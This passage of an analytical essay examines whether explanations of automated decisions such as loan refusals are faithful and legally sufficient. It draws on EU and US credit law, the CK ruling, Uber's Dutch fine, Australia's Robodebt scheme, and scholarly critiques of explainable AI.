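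This should have made the explanation more valuable, because it would show participants whether the AI had misjudged the borrower because of the gap or had other grounds for a label that might still be right. But the amount they would pay for it fell by 25.6 per cent. It rose only when the researcher took them through this reasoning, and then by 23.7 per cent. A loan officer who knew that an applicant was paid fortnightly could make the same mistake by not asking whether a low recorded income had led to the refusal.

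Chan's participants were individuals playing a role, so the results do not measure how often lenders avoid explanations. A real lender may fear a lawsuit more than a lost bonus, and it may want to know about discrimination before a regulator does. But its lawyers might prefer that nobody write the explanation down. Either way, if staff have to request an explanation, they will probably not read it in many of the cases where it would matter.

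### An experiment that would vary the truth

Chan's loan and the MIT Solve competition had real consequences, but many of the other studies used imaginary rulings or practice tasks. More fundamentally, few of them varied whether the explanation was faithful. They compared giving reasons with giving none, or one style of explanation with another. If people trust a decision more after reading an explanation, they may be responding sensibly to good evidence, or almost any fluent text might have had the same effect.

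*The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) comes closer. It studies explanations that a language model writes for film recommendations. In some conditions, the model cannot include truthful information about the viewer's tastes or about how the system chose the film. The researchers ask whether people still intend to follow the recommendation, and whether they think the explanation would help them notice a bad one. But people have little reason to investigate a film recommendation, since a bad one wastes an evening at most.

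A better experiment could use the loan formula. Participants would earn money in short tasks, so that they knew their own incomes, and then apply for a real cash bonus. The researchers would give them all a short job tenure and a flagged postcode, and the formula would refuse those with low incomes. It would also refuse some well-paid participants whose incomes the researchers had deliberately recorded as low.

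Each refused participant would receive, at random, no reasons, a faithful letter about low income and postcode, or an unfaithful one about employment history. The two letters would be equally long and, according to a separate group of readers, equally convincing. An appeal would cost a small fee and win the bonus if the record was wrong. The result to report would be

scrutiny = share of mistaken refusals appealed − share of sound refusals appealed

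In the invented example of 100 refusals, the difference is 0 without reasons, 0.67 with the faithful letter and 0 with the unfaithful one, although both letters reduced appeals by the same amount. The researchers could also give the letters and payslips to people acting as reviewers, and calculate the same difference for the refusals those reviewers overturned. Varying the reviewers' time and pay would show how much their checking depends on each.

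After such an experiment, researchers would need to tell participants that some of the letters were false. A lender should not send false reasons to real applicants, but it could send half of them its usual list of reason codes and the other half a counterfactual checked against the model. To compare the two, the lender would have to count successful appeals and also recheck a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed, because an explanation that discouraged justified appeals would leave wrong refusals unchallenged.

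## What does the law require an explanation to say?

Several laws regulate what a lender must tell the people it refuses, so it cannot freely choose the form of explanation. The laws differ in who must explain, what the explanation must include, and how closely it must match what the model did. The table applies the main ones to an applicant refused by the loan model.

| Law | Who must explain | What the applicant can get | Must it match the model? |
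|---|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 15(1)(h) | The company responsible for the automated decision, sometimes a credit-scoring agency | On request, the procedure and principles behind the result | Yes, it must describe what the company actually applied |
| EU Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | The lender | On request, an explanation of the credit assessment and a review by a person | By implication |
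| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation using the AI system | On request, the system's role and the main elements of the decision | By implication |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | The lender | The specific principal reasons for the refusal | Yes, the reasons must be factors the lender actually scored |
| Australian Privacy Act, from 10 December 2026 | The organisation using the program | A general statement in a privacy policy | Only in general terms |

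### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) sets out exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, have the person's explicit consent, or are authorised by EU or national law. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

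Lenders often buy credit scores from an outside agency, so it can be unclear who made the decision. The German credit agency SCHUFA argued that it only calculated a probability and that the bank decided. The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, rejected this argument in 2023. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract. If the score did not count as a decision, the agency would owe the applicant no explanation, and the bank would be unable to explain a score it had not calculated.

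Suppose an agency ran the loan formula and sold the score of 55 to a lender that refused everyone at 50 or more. Under this ruling, the agency would have made the decision, even if a bank employee signed the letter. It is less clear whether this holds if the employee also reads the file and sometimes approves people with high scores, because "draws strongly" has no numerical threshold.

The Dutch data protection authority's 2025 draft guidance tries to define real human review. As summarised in PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), it would require reviewers to have the authority to overrule the computer and to use that authority when they should. The test is sensible but hard to apply to a single case. An employee who agrees with 95 refusals out of 100 may be deferring to good software, or may not be reading the files.

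### A phone contract for ten euros a month

For years, lawyers disagreed about whether the GDPR gave people a right to an explanation. State and colleagues trace the dispute to the regulation's drafting. The phrase "right to obtain an explanation" appears in Recital 71, part of the introductory text, which helps courts interpret the law but is not binding by itself. Article 15(1)(h) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved", which could mean a general description of the system or an account of one decision.

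A dispute over a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month settled much of this question. An Austrian operator refused the contract to a customer known in the case as CK. It relied on an automated credit check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, although CK's credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025) reports that a court found the agency had failed to give her meaningful information about the logic involved.

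The city of Vienna then had to enforce an order requiring the agency to explain how it had profiled her, as Inventa's *Balancing access and trade secrets in automated credit-scoring* describes. The order was difficult to enforce without knowing what would count as an explanation, so the Vienna Administrative Court put that question to the Court of Justice.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February 2025 that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that the explanation must enable her to understand and challenge the decision. This does not oblige the agency to hand over its algorithm. In the Court's view, a complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because most people could not understand it.

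The word "actually" means that the explanation must be faithful. The letter that gave the loan applicant's short employment history as the reason would fail this requirement, however reasonable it sounded. The letter that gave only the low income is harder to judge. But the Court also wants people to be able to understand which of their personal data the company used, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025). An applicant who was never told about the postcode flag would not know which data the company used.

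The Court suggested that a company could meet its duty by telling people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation. For the 55-point refusal, the company could write that either a higher income or an unflagged postcode would have led to approval, but longer job tenure would not. The Court offered this only as an example. It did not specify how many changes a company has to report or how to choose them, though a company whose model has 200 inputs would have to choose.

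Older guidance from EU regulators is less demanding in places. State and colleagues quote its example of a rejected loan application, in which the lender explains that scoring helps it make "fair and responsible lending decisions" and that it tests its methods regularly. Every applicant would get the same explanation, which may reassure them but gives them nothing to challenge. A lender that sent only this would probably not satisfy the 2025 ruling.

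### Trade secrets, and who can check the explanation

CK's case also raised the question of how she could know that an explanation was true. Her good score did not fit the refusal. The *Opinion of Advocate General Richard de la Tour* (2024), written by an adviser to the Court, lists checking the accuracy of the information among the issues in its heading.

The agency had invoked trade secrets. State and colleagues note that the GDPR protects trade secrets but that regulators do not let companies use them to withhold all information. The Court now requires a company that claims secrecy to give the disputed information to a data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes this as a hearing behind closed doors.

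As a side effect, the procedure lets the authority compare the formula with the explanation, which the applicant cannot do. The authority could notice, for example, that the explanation left out the postcode, but it would have to look for such omissions. The procedure also starts only if the company claims a secret. A company that sends a polished but inaccurate letter without claiming one may never have to show anybody the model, unless the applicant complains.

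Other courts and regulators have been working out what individual explanations should contain. PPC Land reports that a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA in November 2025 to explain individual score calculations. In April 2026 the Dutch authority began consulting on a draft about the right to an explanation, which covers the boundary between general and specific explanations and the limits of trade secrecy. Most of these rights depend on a request, so they do little for people who don't know about them. A survey the authority published the same month found that almost two in five Dutch residents did not know they could ask for human intervention.

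### New duties, postponed duties and a proposed change

Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, closes one gap in the GDPR. It covers any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person makes the final decision. The borrower can ask the lender for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. The borrower can also give their own view and ask for a review.

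A lender whose staff carefully considered each score might therefore fall outside Article 22 but would still owe an explanation under the directive. The applicant could also ask the lender directly, without having to work out whether an agency had made the decision. The phrase "clear and comprehensible" covers only how an explanation reads, but a court would probably interpret the duty as requiring accuracy too, because a false account hardly explains the assessment.

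The AI Act extends explanations beyond credit. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, describe three sets of duties for high-risk AI systems, which include credit scoring:

- Under Article 11, the company that supplies the system must document its design, logic and performance.
- Under Articles 13 and 14, the supplier must tell users how to interpret the outputs and supervise the system.
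- Under Article 86, the organisation using the system must give people affected by a decision "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation, so it may add little for borrowers. It could matter more to a job applicant rejected after software ranked the candidates, if a manager really made the choice. Article 22 would not cover the manager's decision, but the employer would still have to explain what part the ranking played. The explanation would have to cover the manager's reasons as well as the reasons for the ranking, and no tool that tests the software can supply the manager's reasons.

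The Act might not apply to the loan formula if people wrote it by hand, because Recital 12 excludes systems that only follow rules defined by people. If a computer had learned the same formula from past repayments, the Act could apply, even though an applicant would see no difference.

The AI Act's high-risk duties were due to apply to credit scoring from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the main high-risk duties, so there is some uncertainty about when it applies. In practice, people will probably have to wait until December 2027 to rely on it, because it depends on the system being high-risk.

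A separate Digital Omnibus proposal, which the European Commission published in November 2025, would amend the GDPR. According to PPC Land, it would turn Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions under which companies may use automated decisions. It would also state that a company can make a decision by computer alone even if a person could have made it. The proposal had not become law by August 2026. It would make fully automated refusals easier to defend, but would not obviously remove the right to information in Article 15.

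### The American duty to give principal reasons

The United States has long required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must notify the applicant, normally within 30 days of receiving a completed application. It must either state its reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the reasons to be specific and to be the principal ones, so a lender cannot just say that the applicant did not reach the qualifying score.

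The regulation's official commentary contains the clearest requirement for faithfulness in any of these laws. The lender may cite only factors it actually scored, and it must give the real reason even if the applicant may not see how that reason relates to creditworthiness. The loan company would therefore not be allowed to replace an odd-looking postcode rule with a more familiar reason, such as employment history.

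However, the commentary does not require a lender to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason, even without the word "short". The notice for the 55-point refusal could therefore list "income" and "area of residence" without mentioning that the postcode flag only mattered because the income was low. The commentary also suggests that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help. It does not specify how to choose among reasons that act together, as the case study of baseline Shapley values found.

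The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, applied these rules to complex models in two circulars. In 2022 it took the position that a lender may not use a model so complex that the lender cannot identify specific and accurate reasons for a refusal. It also warned that post-hoc explanations are approximations, and that lenders must be able to check their accuracy. The 2023 circular said that a lender may not tick the nearest item on the regulator's sample checklist of reasons if that item does not reflect the actual reason.

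Circulars are guidance, and the Bureau can withdraw them without changing the law. Lenders would still have to give specific reasons, because the Act and the regulation require it. Withdrawal would remove the Bureau's explicit view that a model's complexity does not excuse a lender from this duty.

European law requires more explanation of the logic behind a decision, while American law is more precise about the reasons that must be given. An American applicant should get a short, accurate list of reasons whether software or a person made the decision. A European applicant may be entitled to learn how the factors worked together, but usually has to ask, and may have to go to court to find out how much detail the right includes.

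### Disclosure without individual reasons

Australia imposes a much lighter duty. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by its Privacy Act must state in their privacy policies what kinds of personal information they use in computer programs that make, or substantially help to make, decisions that significantly affect people. They must also describe the kinds of decisions. These rules do not require them to give each person reasons.

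The loan company could comply with a sentence such as "We use computer programs to assess loan applications, based on information about your income, employment and address." This is true, and it might alert someone that the lender uses addresses. But it would still be true if the lender moved the 20 points from the postcode combination to job tenure, so it does not explain why any particular applicant was refused. A regulator or journalist could still use such policies to find out which companies make automated decisions, which is difficult if companies do not have to disclose it.

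UK law is now more permissive than EU law about automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows companies to rely on their "legitimate interests" to justify some of these decisions, as Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) explains. A company that does so must provide information about the decisions and a way to contest them, including human review.

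### What Uber's fine was for

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated decisions about drivers between 2018 and 2022. The authority made two findings, and PPC Land notes that its published summary does not divide the fine between them, so it is unclear how much of the fine was for poor explanation.

One finding concerned the decisions themselves, so even a perfect explanation would not have fixed the problem. Uber's software temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud, such as taking a detour to raise the fare. Drivers with low customer ratings could lose their accounts temporarily or permanently. The French regulator CNIL, which worked on the case, explains in *Automated decisions* (2026) that these counted as automated decisions because no person took part, and that they significantly affected drivers by stopping their income.

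The other finding was that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions. According to PPC Land, telling drivers only that their accounts were deactivated did not meet the duty to provide meaningful information. *Uber Fined Nearly €825 Million Over Automated Driver Deactivations*, an analysis by the compliance company Kaamel, cites a press report that the authority considered the reasons insufficient for drivers to understand and challenge the decisions. The authority had not published the full decision when Kaamel wrote, so the contents of Uber's notices were not public.

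Uber has appealed. According to Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber denies ever having automated permanent deactivations and describes the fraud suspensions as usually brief. It also calls the fine disproportionate because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That number covers one year and one reason for deactivation, so it does not show how many drivers the software suspended.

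This fine is separate from an earlier one of €10 million, which the same authority imposed on Uber in 2023 for a lack of transparency. The Brussels Times' *Uber fined €10 million for lack of transparency in the Netherlands* reports that Uber had been unclear about how long it kept drivers' data and which countries outside Europe received it, which are failures of disclosure rather than of explaining decisions.

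In the two 2026 findings, as summarised, the authority objected to the lack of human involvement and to a shortage of information, not to a false explanation. A case against a company that gave fluent, detailed and wrong reasons would better test whether European regulators enforce faithfulness, and they would need access to the model to bring one.

Platform workers will soon have more specific rights under the Platform Work Directive, which EU countries must put into national law by 2 December 2026. According to Kaamel, a human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, and the platform must state its reasons. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must normally send a precise and substantiated written reply within two weeks. A driver suspended over a supposed detour could then ask which trip was involved and explain that the road had been closed.

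### Do the tools produce what the law requires?

None of these laws requires a company to use LIME, SHAP or any other particular method. To help companies choose, Sovrano and colleagues ranked ten methods against the AI Act. They began with methods that appeared in at least 10 of 30 recent surveys. They scored each from 1 to 5 on properties such as stability (similar cases get similar explanations) and sparsity (the explanation uses few features). A legal expert on the team judged which properties each article of the Act requires.

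For Article 86, the overall score works out as

score = (faithfulness + robustness + sparsity) / 3

Each part is a mark divided by 5. Faithfulness averages two marks, one for citing only inputs that matter and one for leaving none of them out. Robustness combines stability with resistance to manipulation, which gets half weight because, on the paper's reading, the Act requires it only partially. The table shows the results for five methods. DiCE generates counterfactuals, and RuleSHAP uses SHAP values to help build a set of rules.

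| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Sparsity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| DiCE | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

SHAP ranks first, mainly on marks that are open to question. It gets full marks for faithfulness, including for leaving out no relevant input. Yet a refusal notice based on SHAP could omit the postcode if the lender compared the applicant with someone from another flagged area. The researchers based the marks on a review of published research rather than new tests of the methods. ChatGPT made the first estimates, which the researchers then changed.

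DiCE loses most of its points on stability, where it scores 1 out of 5 because different runs can return different counterfactuals. If it scored 4, as SHAP does, the two methods would tie at 0.80. Variation between runs is a problem if the lender sends only one result, since two identical applicants could receive different reasons. But the lender could avoid this by reporting all the smallest changes, of which the loan model has only two.

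Sovrano and colleagues checked whether their ranking depended on the weights they had given to the Act's requirements, and found that changing those weights by up to 0.2 left the order the same. They did not vary the methods' marks in this check, though the marks seem more doubtful than the weights. They warn that the scores do not prove compliance and are meaningful only in comparison with the other methods on the list. They suggest using the ranking to find promising methods, which is reasonable as long as the lender then tests the chosen method on its own model.

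The ranking also leaves out models that people can read without a separate explanation tool. A lender that used a published scorecard would not need SHAP to document the model's logic under Article 11, because the scorecard already contains that logic. The lender might still need help explaining an individual result to an applicant.

State and colleagues asked legal experts directly about two kinds of explanation for an invented credit decision, SHAP values and examples of similar applicants with a different outcome. They collected nine usable questionnaires and six interviews. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. Their views on compliance were mixed, so the researchers could not conclude that any of the methods satisfied the GDPR.

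Fifteen responses, some of which may come from the same people, cannot settle a legal question, but the experts' reasoning is informative. Their views on whether an explanation complied depended closely on how well it would help the person exercise their rights. The Court's test in CK's case is similar: whether someone can understand and challenge the decision. An average of marks for faithfulness, stability and length is further from that test, because a high average can hide a failure that makes a challenge impossible, such as a missing postcode.

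*How should AI decisions be explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) compares explanation methods with the requirements of several areas of European law, including data protection and product liability. It concludes that each area requires different properties and that existing methods do not fully provide them, particularly faithfulness and an indication of how certain an explanation is. A single method is therefore unlikely to comply with the law in every area.

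For the loan model, a lender could write a refusal letter that meets most of these demands without an attribution method:

> We refused your application because your risk score was 55, and we refuse applications at 50 or more. Our records show a low income and an address in an area we treat as higher risk, which together added 20 points. With a higher income or a different area, your score would have been below 50. More time in your job would not have changed the result. If any of these details are wrong, you can ask a member of staff to correct them and review the decision.

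The lender could check every statement about the score by looking at the trace and rerunning the model three times. The letter gives American applicants specific reasons based on factors the lender actually scored, and gives European applicants the logic of the decision and the effect of changing their data. If the model were a neural network with 200 inputs, the lender would find it much harder to know whether it had found the right combination of inputs. It would also have to decide whether it was willing to tell people that their address had counted against them.

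## Does a faithful explanation make anyone accountable?

A refusal letter can describe a decision accurately without showing that the organisation had the right to make it. Australia's Robodebt scheme is a good test of how much that matters, because its rule was simpler than most credit models. From 2015 to 2019, the government used the scheme to identify people who had supposedly been overpaid welfare benefits and to demand the money back.

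### A rule that fits into one sentence

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report on six people involved in the scheme, describes the procedure:

1. Take the person's income for the whole tax year from the tax office's records.
2. Divide it by 26, the number of fortnights in a year.
3. Compare the result with the income the person reported for each fortnight on benefit.
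4. If the average is higher, invite the person to prove that they did not under-report.
5. If they fail to prove it, demand repayment.

Suppose a student earns $2,000 a fortnight from July to December, then studies from January to June, earning nothing and claiming a benefit. The Australian tax year starts in July, so both periods fall in the same tax year, and the student's annual income is $26,000.

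| Period | Actual income per fortnight | Income reported to the benefits agency | Income assumed by averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 fortnights of work, no benefit | $2,000 | None required | $1,000 |
| 13 fortnights of study, on benefit | $0 | $0 | $1,000 |

Suppose, for simplicity, that the benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $200. At an income of $1,000, it would fall by $400. The agency would demand 13 × $400 = $5,200 from a student who had reported every fortnight correctly and owed nothing.

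Averaging gives the right answer for people who earn the same amount every fortnight. But almost nobody with an income during the scheme had completely stable earnings, according to social policy expert Peter Whiteford's analysis of government data, summarised in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*. The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* adds that averaging suits students particularly badly, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

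The agency could have given this student a faithful explanation: "We divided your annual income by 26 and assumed you earned that amount every fortnight. You must repay the benefit you would not have received on that income." Anyone with a calculator could check it. A counterfactual explanation would be just as accurate but rather absurd: the student would owe nothing if they had not worked from July to December.

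But the rule was unlawful. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with legal powers, concluded in 2023 that the scheme did not calculate income as Australia's Social Security Act requires, because it made too little allowance for people who earned little or nothing while on benefit. A trace of the calculation would have shown the number 26, but it could not have revealed that the rule was unlawful, because the program did not contain the Act.

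### What exposed the scheme, and what happened next

The rule's simplicity did help its critics. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, by the end of 2016 people were publicly questioning the accuracy of averaging and suggesting that it might be unlawful. The agency paused the scheme in January 2017. In April, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates government departments, concluded that the scheme complied with legislation, and the agency restarted it.

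People who challenged their debts often won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* refers to many tribunal decisions against averaging, but the scheme continued until 2019. In September that year the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, gave the opinion that aspects of averaging broke the law.

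Two months later the government conceded a test case brought by Deanna Amato, as Victoria Legal Aid's *‘I hope everyone gets the opportunity for justice’* (2019) reports. The agency had demanded $2,754 from her, added a penalty when she did not reply, and seized her tax refund. According to Victoria Legal Aid, she did not know about the debt because the agency had been writing to an old address. Even a perfect explanation in those letters would not have helped her. Information Age's *Court finds robodebt unlawful* quotes the court orders, which described the conclusion that she owed money as "irrational, in the requisite legal sense".

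The government then cancelled the debts based on averaging and promised to refund what people had paid. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, Murphy (2021) approved the settlement of a class action. According to that judgment, the government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people (reported in Jenkins, 2021, *Robodebt failures ‘should have been obvious’ to senior public servants, judge finds*). The settlement's $112 million was for interest and legal costs, on top of the cancelled debts (Human Rights Law Centre, *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*).

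The Royal Commission then uncovered new evidence, which reopened the case. The court set the first settlement aside, and the claimants amended their claims. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the judgment on a new settlement, also concerns misfeasance in public office. This legal wrong depends on what officials knew, or recklessly ignored, about the limits of their power.

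The anti-corruption investigation also concerned what people knew. After hearing more than 40 witnesses, the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two of the six people had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled another department while officials were preparing the proposal for ministers in 2015, and the other intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The Commission cleared the other four. It referred neither of the two for prosecution, partly because a criminal court could not use key admissions they had made to investigators.

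So the consequences were large for the government, and slow and limited for individuals. Investigators identified those individuals by finding out who had received legal advice and what they had told others about it. The Royal Commission found, for example, that the proposal put to ministers did not mention averaging or the legal obstacles to it, although the department responsible for welfare policy had advised that averaging was unlawful. No explanation of the student's $5,200 debt would have contained any of this.

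### Explaining a decision and defending it

The student's explanation would have lacked a justification, an argument that the demand was lawful. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, argues that people refused credit are also owed a justification. In his view, a lender that provides only technical details creates a "regulatory fiction", because it formally complies with a duty of transparency while giving applicants nothing they can use.

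Górski borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery (how somebody reached a conclusion) and the context of justification (the reasons that support it). People expect a judgment to set out the facts, the relevant law, and an argument that connects them, not to describe which of the judge's neurons fired. He also compares a credit score to an expert witness's opinion. A Polish court may rely on such an opinion but cannot justify its judgment merely by citing it, and he thinks a bank should not be able to justify a refusal merely by citing a score.

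Under Górski's proposal, the loan letter would have to justify the decision as well as explain it. He quotes the EU Consumer Credit Directive, which limits credit assessments to relevant, accurate, necessary and proportionate information about "income and expenses and other financial and economic circumstances". In a faithful letter, the lender would tell the applicant that a low income in a flagged postcode added 20 points. To justify the decision, the lender would also have to argue that an address is an economic circumstance, that it needed to know the address, and that adding 20 points was proportionate. The applicant could dispute each claim and might win.

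Górski is less convincing when he treats technical explanations as useless to the public. His evidence is mostly that lawyers and other non-specialists did not know how to interpret highlighted text and attribution charts. A statement like "we would have approved the loan without the postcode flag" is much easier to understand. Górski himself lists discovering discrimination and learning how to reverse a decision among the uses of explanations. An applicant probably needs the explanation first, to know which part of the decision the lender has to defend.

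### When the justification comes afterwards

Górski suggests that language models could write these justifications from the case file and the output of explanation tools, with logical rules to guard against invented facts. But the reasons a language model gives may be rationalisations, even if they include legal citations.

Some scholars think it matters little whether an explanation is faithful. Babic and Cohen (2023) discuss two such arguments in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield holds that a bank need only give legitimate reasons that fit the facts, so if an applicant's income and work experience are both low, the bank may cite either one, even if it does not know which led its model to refuse the applicant. Mathilde Cohen separates motivating reasons, which actually led to a decision, from normative reasons, which could justify it.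 She argues that the law rarely requires judges to disclose their motivating reasons.

Babic and Cohen reply with the example of a judge who gives Black defendants longer sentences out of racism and always cites their lack of remorse. Lack of remorse may be a good reason for a longer sentence, but the judge never cites it against white defendants, so it cannot be why the two groups receive different sentences. The judgments are discriminatory as a set, although each looks acceptable when read alone. Like the loan letter about short employment history, each judgment gives a respectable reason that was not the real one.

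Robodebt is a real example of a legal defence that arrived late. According to Royal Commission findings quoted by the National Anti-Corruption Commission, lawyers advised in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A second legal advice followed in 2017, when the scheme was already running and the Ombudsman was investigating. The Royal Commission considered this advice incorrect and thought that pressure on the lawyer had influenced it. The Ombudsman received both advices, along with a false account of how the scheme had changed between them.

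A justification therefore needs some connection to the decision it defends, which can be checked in several ways. The organisation can write down its legal grounds before it starts using a rule. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended this for government budget proposals, which should state whether they need a change in the law and include any legal advice on that question. For a single decision, an investigator can rerun the model without the cited factor and see whether the result changes. An investigator can also check whether the organisation treated other people the same way when the same reason applied to them.

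Courts can also help. Babic and Cohen cite an American ruling from 1943 under which a court may uphold an agency's action only on the grounds the agency relied on when it acted, even if its lawyers later think of a better argument. Such a rule gives an organisation a reason to work out its justification in advance, though the rule depends on reliable records of those grounds.

### Two arguments against explaining models to the public

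Babic and Cohen mainly criticize explanation software itself. The "bait and switch" in their title is that people want the actual reasons for a decision, but the software gives them reasons from a different model. They compare it to a court clerk who is asked why a judge refused someone parole. The clerk looks through the morning's cases, notices that everyone who got parole had earned a high school diploma in prison, and tells the prisoner that not having one was the reason. The pattern is real, but the clerk doesn't know whether the judge considered diplomas.

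They also give the example of an invented law school that admits students based on their undergraduate grades and their score on the LSAT, an entrance exam. A small neural network makes the decisions, and a LIME-style straight line approximates it. The line fits well near the average applicant. For someone with a very high exam score of 175, however, the line puts the grade average needed for admission at about 3.0, when the network's actual threshold is about 3.4. An applicant who relied on the explanation and reapplied with a 3.0 would be rejected again. The school could fit a different line for that applicant, but then two students who compared their explanations would find different rules.

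Babic and Cohen conclude that such explanations cannot guide people's actions, reveal the real reasons for a decision, or show whether anyone deserves blame. They prefer readable models but would not require them everywhere. In their example, the readable model is wrong about nine of 150 students and the network is wrong about six. They think lawmakers should openly address this trade-off between readability and accuracy. They tentatively support banning opaque models where democratic freedoms or fair procedure are at stake.

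In *The Case Against Explainability*, Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) reach a similar conclusion by asking why the law requires people to give reasons. They identify four functions of giving reasons and compare each with what an explanation of an AI system offers the person affected.

| What giving reasons does in law | Does explaining an AI system to the person affected do the same? |
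|---|---|
| Leads to better and fairer decisions, because people who must give reasons take more care | No, because a model feels no such pressure |
| Helps people challenge decisions | Poorly, because the output is an approximation that laypeople struggle to read |
| Respects the people involved as capable of reasoning | Doubtful, because no person is giving the reasons |
| Strengthens the authority of the decision-maker | Yes, and possibly too well |

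The last row worries them most, because explanations that mainly make people accept decisions are useful to the organisation whether or not the decisions are right. They cite research in which people were more willing to comply with a computer's request when it came with an empty justification, and a review showing that researchers had become more interested in making explanations persuasive than in making systems transparent. They suggest that a right to explanation may sometimes do people more harm than good, though they acknowledge having no alternative to offer.

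Their first row depends on treating the model as the decision-maker. The people who choose the model can feel pressure even though the model cannot. If a lender's managers knew that every refusal letter would mention the postcode flag, they might think harder about whether to use it. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues allow for some effect on designers and users but expect it to be small, and they present no evidence either way. Robodebt suggests that the pressure has to reach the right people at the right time. A duty to give ministers a legal reason in 2015 might have stopped the scheme, while sending the student a reason in 2016 might have done little.

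### What an explanation is still good for

Both papers' arguments, like Rudin's case against imitation models, are much weaker when someone has checked the explanation by rerunning the model. Explanations checked this way have at least three uses.

An explanation can reveal a wrong input. If the agency had stated in its letter that it assumed an income of $1,000 for each fortnight in March, the student would have known at once that this was false and could have sent bank statements. As with the misread payslip, the person affected may be the only one who knows the true figure.

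An explanation can also show that a decision relied on a forbidden factor. If a law banned lenders from using addresses, the counterfactual about the postcode flag would be strong evidence that this lender had broken the law.

Finally, an explanation helps people prepare an appeal. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues themselves list this among the benefits of giving reasons, because reasons let people build better arguments and judge their chances beforehand. An applicant who knows that job tenure made no difference can leave it out and concentrate on income and postcode. This only helps if someone hears the appeal and has the power to change the result.

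### People rationalise too

Defenders of automated decisions sometimes reply that human explanations are no better. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often cannot observe the causes of their own judgements and report causes that seem plausible. In one of their experiments, shoppers comparing identical pairs of stockings tended to prefer those on the right, but none of them gave position as a reason.

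Babic and Cohen accept that judges rationalise too. They think the law tolerates this because a judge may be unable to find the real reason by introspection, and nobody can demand the impossible. A lender, however, can choose a model that people can interpret. This is a fair argument for holding software to a higher standard of faithfulness. But it does not explain why people should trust an official who may be rationalising. The usual answer is that others can question officials, hold them to their stated reasons, and punish them.

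An investigator can run a model on thousands of altered cases. No official would put up with that much questioning, and the model has no motive to hide the results. But the runs show only what the model would decide. To learn whether its owner had received legal advice, the investigator has to ask a person, who may mislead them. The Ombudsman asked in 2017 and got a false account. Later investigators, who could compel documents and testimony, found out what had happened.

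Wasserman Rozen and colleagues point out that stated reasons bind people because a reason usually rests on a rule broader than the case. A judge who cites one defendant's lack of remorse is committed to treating it as relevant for the next defendant, and a lawyer can hold the judge to that. A fixed scoring formula is more consistent than any judge, but a LIME explanation of its decisions commits nobody to anything, because LIME fits a new formula for each applicant. If the lender wants its reasons to bind it in future cases, it has to adopt them as its own policy.

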